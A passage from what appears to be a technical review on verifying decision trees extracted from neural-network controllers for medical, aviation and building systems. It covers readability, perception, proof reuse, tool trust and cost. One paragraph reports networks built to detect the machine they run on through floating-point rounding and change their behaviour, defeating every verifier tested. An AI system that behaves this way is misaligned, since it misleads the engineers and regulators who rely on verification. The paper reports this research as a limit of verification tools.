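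The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need third-party conformity assessment, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. A change to the AI does not require a new assessment if the developer specified it in advance and the original assessment covered it. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Whether a decision tree counts as AI under the Act may depend on how engineers made it. The Act's definition covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the Commission's guidelines exclude rules written entirely by people. Thresholds that an algorithm learned from a neural network are unlikely to qualify for that exclusion.

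## Barriers common to the three fields

### How large a tree people can follow

A program can check all 1,646 leaves of An and colleagues' tree for Tucson, but a person reading them all would make mistakes. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested how well students, data-mining experts and other computer specialists understood small trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Of the 69 respondents, 52 answered all 98 questions. Experts took a median of 13 seconds to find the tree's answer for a single case and were right 99% of the time. At those rates, tracing one case for every leaf of the Tucson tree would take almost six hours and produce about 16 errors. The true figures would probably be higher, because the study's trees had at most seven tests on a path and the Tucson tree must have at least 11 on its longest.

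The difficulty also depended on the task. For a single case, the length of the path mattered most. When people had to check whether the tree agreed with a known rule, or discover something unusual in it, they had to look at more of the tree, and the number of leaves mattered more. On the discovery questions, experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

These results suggest dividing the work so that leaf-box checks cover the whole tree and people read only the path behind a particular action. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine for the length of an explanation that people can understand. A tree with at most nine tests on any path can still have 512 leaves, so a limit on path length is much easier to meet than the same limit on total size.

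Piltaver and colleagues warn against extending their 2016 findings to large trees, and there is little other evidence on how readable large trees are. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and acknowledge that user studies are still needed. Their LunarLander tree has 29 leaves, which makes it almost three times the size of the largest tree in the 2016 study.

People without technical training may struggle even with small decision trees. Several participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for ordinary users, did not understand a tree with two features and two layers of tests. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions better from a tree than from a written description, yet they rated one of the written versions more useful. *Interactive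 Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) found that people used tree patterns well while they could see them, but much less well from memory. A nurse or pilot would therefore need to see the relevant path on a screen.

Some published trees look more readable than the policies they represent. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026, *ReShap*) copied networks that play video games into trees. They drew the trees with at most three tests per path but measured the performance of the full trees. In the drawing for one Ms. Pac-Man network, a leaf gives the same action for 76,141 recorded states, although the network chose a different action in 242 of them. The full tree may treat those 242 states differently, but the drawing doesn't show whether it does.

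### Images, text and long histories

The Ms. Pac-Man trees also show that thresholds can be impossible to judge when a controller works from images. A neural network first compresses four video frames, or 28,224 pixel values, into 16 numbers, and the tree tests those numbers. One test is whether F13 is at most 0.81. The trees for two of the three networks earned almost exactly the same reward as the networks, but F13 has no descriptive name or unit, so nobody can judge whether 0.81 is a sensible threshold. In LunarLander, the inputs are physical quantities, so a reader can easily understand the first test in one tree, which is whether the craft is descending faster than 0.05.

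Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out the Ms. Pac-Man tree's action from a list of feature values. This measures whether people can follow the tree's comparisons, which they can do perfectly without understanding what is happening in the game.

The same problem limits which safety rules engineers can prove. They can still compute a leaf box for F13, F7 and F11, but they cannot state the rule "never move towards a nearby ghost" in those terms, because none of the 16 numbers stands for a ghost. Text raises the same difficulty because a language model also turns it into unnamed numbers. Marzari and colleagues add that many network verifiers assume piecewise linear operations, but Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use operations that are not piecewise linear.

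The usual remedy is to put a perception stage in front of the tree, a program that turns the image into named quantities such as the distance to an obstacle. The proof can then allow for the perception stage's error. For example, if a drone must turn whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres, and the perception stage never overestimates the distance by more than 2 metres, the leaf-box check must show that the tree turns at every reported distance up to 12 metres.

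The weak point is the 2-metre limit on the error. Engineers can measure the error on test images, but they cannot prove a limit for all images because nobody can define exactly which images show an obstacle 10 metres away. Network verifiers can help with part of the problem. *NNV3* (2026) describes a tool that now handles video and three-dimensional images, with a probabilistic check when an exact proof is out of reach. Such tools typically show that small changes to a given image do not alter the output, but not that the original output was right. The taxiing benchmark avoids this problem by generating its images from a few named quantities, but its proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce.

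Qian and colleagues plan to use vision-language models to find meaningful features. This would give the thresholds names, but it would also add another large network whose errors engineers would have to limit. Another approach is to look for meaning inside the controller. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) derives short logical rules from the neurons of a network that steers from images. In a small test, described in the paper as a minimal experiment, people who read the rules guessed the robot's steering direction correctly more often than chance.

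Many controllers for partly hidden systems use recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step. This memory is another barrier to verification. Marzari and colleagues explain that most verification methods ignore it or follow it for only a fixed number of steps. Verifying a controller over long histories requires knowing which memory contents can occur. Standard methods also include contents that no real history could produce, so they raise false alarms.

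Sometimes engineers can replace a long history with one added memory variable that has a name. An insulin controller can keep an estimate A of the insulin still active in the body and update it every five minutes. With an invented clearance rate of 5% per step, the update is

A′ = 0.95 · A + dose

Suppose the rule is that A must never exceed 5 units. For a leaf that covers values of A from 3 to 4, the highest possible next value is 0.95 × 4 + dose, so the dose can be at most 1.2 units. For a leaf that covers 4 to 5 units, the dose can be at most 0.25 units. If every leaf passes, each step that starts with A at or below 5 also ends there, so the leaf-box check proves the rule for a whole course of treatment. The previous advisory in ACAS Xu's state is the same kind of memory variable as A.

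The proof covers only the formula, so the true amount of insulin will exceed A in a person who clears insulin more slowly than the formula assumes. The remedy also requires engineers to know which part of the history matters, and doctors do not know this for sepsis.

### When the policy or the plant changes

A new tree, a worn valve or a new obstacle can each invalidate a proof, but the amount of work to repeat varies.

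| What changes | Leaf-box check | Closed-loop proof |
|---|---|---|
| The action in one leaf | Repeat for that leaf | Still valid if no run could reach the leaf, otherwise repeat |
| The whole tree, after retraining | Repeat for every leaf | Repeat |
| The plant | Still valid, if the rule still makes sense | Repeat with a new model |
| The specification | Repeat for the new rule | Repeat for the new rule |

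Change is hardly a barrier for single-decision rules on a tree, because repeating the whole check takes so little compute. Verifying a network takes longer, so several methods reuse earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) speeds up the verification of an updated network by starting from the stored proof for the old one, which works because the two networks behave similarly. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of choices that the solver already ruled out in related queries.

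Proofs can be reused safely only if the system rechecks every part that changed and every part that depends on it, and its record of the dependencies is complete. A missing entry could leave an outdated proof in place. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) proves these conditions for hardware design.

The most useful methods for closed-loop proofs limit the loss of validity to the part of the state space that changed. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) starts from a certificate, a function C of the state that is at most 1 at the starting states and falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. The probability that C ever reaches a value k is therefore at most 1/k. If C is at least 8.33 in every unsafe state, the system avoids them all with a probability of at least 1 − 1/8.33, or about 88%.

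Now suppose that conditions change in a known region, for example because of a water spill. In the worst case, entering the region means failure. The new guarantee is therefore

min(old guarantee, 1 − 1/C_min)

where C_min is the lowest value of C in the changed region. In an example by Lutz and colleagues, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a guarantee of 0.88, and then an obstacle appears in a different room. The formula lowers the guarantee to 0.70, which corresponds to a C_min of about 3.3. The calculation needs no training and no knowledge of what the change does, and in their experiments it reduced the computing cost by three orders of magnitude. If C_min is below 1, no guarantee survives.

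If a weaker guarantee is not enough, the controller needs repair. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around a new obstacle and keep the old network and its certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first look for a new certificate for the existing policy. If that fails, they adjust the policy and the certificate together, and as a last resort they retrain both, still only within the box. Finally, they check that the old and new certificates fit together where the system crosses the box's border.

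Lv and colleagues' repair method succeeded in every case on four simulated benchmarks with five new obstacles, and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair method was 17.3 times faster. The repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward than the originals.

Both methods require engineers to know where the change is, so they suit a robot with a new obstacle better than a hospital with new treatment habits or a pump that has worn throughout its range. For gradual changes like the last two, engineers can build a margin into the original proof. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) uses such a margin to transfer a certificate from a simple model of a flying object to a full model of a quadrotor. The system can also monitor whether the margin still holds. If a proof assumes that heating warms a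 room by 0.8 to 1.2 degrees per quarter-hour, a logged rise of 1.3 degrees in that time means the proof no longer applies and the conventional controller should take over.

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, handles changes to the policy itself by retraining a decision tree from counterexamples, the states where a proof failed. The same verifier can check the new tree. On cart-pole, a retrained tree replaces the current one only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps, so retraining never weakens the guarantee. Two rounds of this gave as many proved steps as ten rounds of retraining without counterexamples.

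König and colleagues suspect that the retrained cart-pole trees lost reward because training runs ended at step 200, while the reward is measured over 500 steps. On continuous Mountain Car, the trees before retraining were proven to reach the hilltop from only 56% of starting positions on average. After at most five rounds of retraining, the trees in most runs were proven to reach it from every starting position, and the average reward rose from 84 to 92.

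VESPA verifies every new tree from scratch. König and colleagues kept the plant the same throughout, but VESPA's loop could also respond to a changed plant if engineers gave the verifier and simulator the new equations. VESPA has worked only on small problems with known dynamics.

### Trusting the tools

Getting from the oracle to running code takes an extraction program, a solver and usually a code generator, and each can contain errors. The extraction program needs the least trust, because a proof that covers everything that matters about the tree holds however the tree was produced. An incomplete specification weakens this argument, because the extraction program may have introduced a fault that none of the rules covers.

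The solver is harder to do without. Wrong answers in the 2026 verification competition show that programming errors are common, but even a correctly programmed verifier can be wrong about a deployed network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the output a network would have in exact arithmetic, while real computers round every result. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

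Szász and colleagues built networks that use differences in floating-point rounding to detect the machine they run on and change their behaviour. Every verifier the team tested gave wrong results for these networks. The risk is much smaller for an honest developer, whose network contains no such trap, but verification still does not strictly give a mathematical guarantee for the running program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates that account for rounding.

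Decision trees that test one quantity at a time largely avoid the problem, because they compare numbers without adding them up. Only the thresholds can shift, when they are rounded for storage. Laflamme and colleagues' gear table has a threshold at 39.54 km/h, which a 32-bit number stores as about 39.540001. A speed between the two values would select a different entry from the one in the proof. The gap is far smaller than any sensor error, and engineers can remove the mismatch by using the stored value in the proof.

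Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough to replace a check that people would otherwise carry out. In aviation, the standard DO-330 governs it. The requirements are stricter for a tool that could put an error into the flight software, such as a code generator, than for one that could only fail to notice an error, such as a solver. Engineers can avoid qualifying a tool if they verify its output in another way. Boniol and colleagues did this by comparing their code with every entry of the ACAS Xu tables.

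No such complete comparison is possible with continuous inputs, but a leaf-box check takes so little code that two engineers can program it separately and compare the results. A closed-loop proof depends on a much larger program. The best answer there is a solver that produces proofs a small, separately tested program can check, as the competition's organizers want.

### Who writes the specification

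Every proof also depends on people being able to tell whether a specification matches what they intend. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom reported being familiar with formal methods. The participants saw a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They averaged 45% correct, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three possible answers.

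People tended to accept specifications, so they were usually right about the valid ones but usually made the dangerous error of accepting those that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formula in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no measurable difference. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

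People may find it easier to judge examples than formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user only marks example runs as acceptable or not and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each answer eliminates every candidate formula that conflicts with it. If each answer removed half the candidates, 20 would be enough to single out one formula among a million. The published example used a simulated user, which does not tire or make mistakes.

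A language model can also translate a written rule, with the user choosing between competing translations. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that this choice arose in only a few cases in its data sets and that a larger study may be necessary.

Language models already do other parts of the work well. When Gross had them write policy networks, the policies in all 18 runs achieved the best possible probability before any feedback, but somebody still had to write the environment model and the property. For *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that an extracted controller is exactly equivalent to its target for inputs of any length. Programs checked the finite parts of these proofs, and the researchers checked the rest.

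Machine-written proofs and certificates are promising because a program can check them much more easily than it can find them. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests language models on such certificates. But no proof can show that an environment model matches a real room or patient, so engineers have to compare the model with measurements, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Cost and use in practice

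Published work on extraction reports computing times far more often than the hours people spend on models and rules. Each of Gross's three case studies needed its own environment model. A company without a specialist in formal methods would have to hire or train one.

Whether extracting and verifying a policy is worth the cost depends on how many copies of the controller will run. An and colleagues' decision tree for Pittsburgh saved about 150 kWh in a 463 m² building over a simulated January. At 15 cents per kWh, that is about 22 dollars, typically less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. The method can pay for itself in buildings only if one specification and one proof cover many of them, for instance by allowing for a range of heating and cooling rates. For a collision-avoidance system, the cost can be spread over a whole fleet, but approval adds much more work.

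Marzari and colleagues write that learned controllers still see limited use in high-stakes settings because they lack rigorous guarantees. For extracted policies, guarantees alone have not yet been enough to bring them into regular use. The heating trees, the gear table and the power-grid tree ran only in simulation, the collision-avoidance code ran only on test computers, and the sepsis trees were evaluated only on past records. None of these works gives evidence of an extracted policy in regular service.
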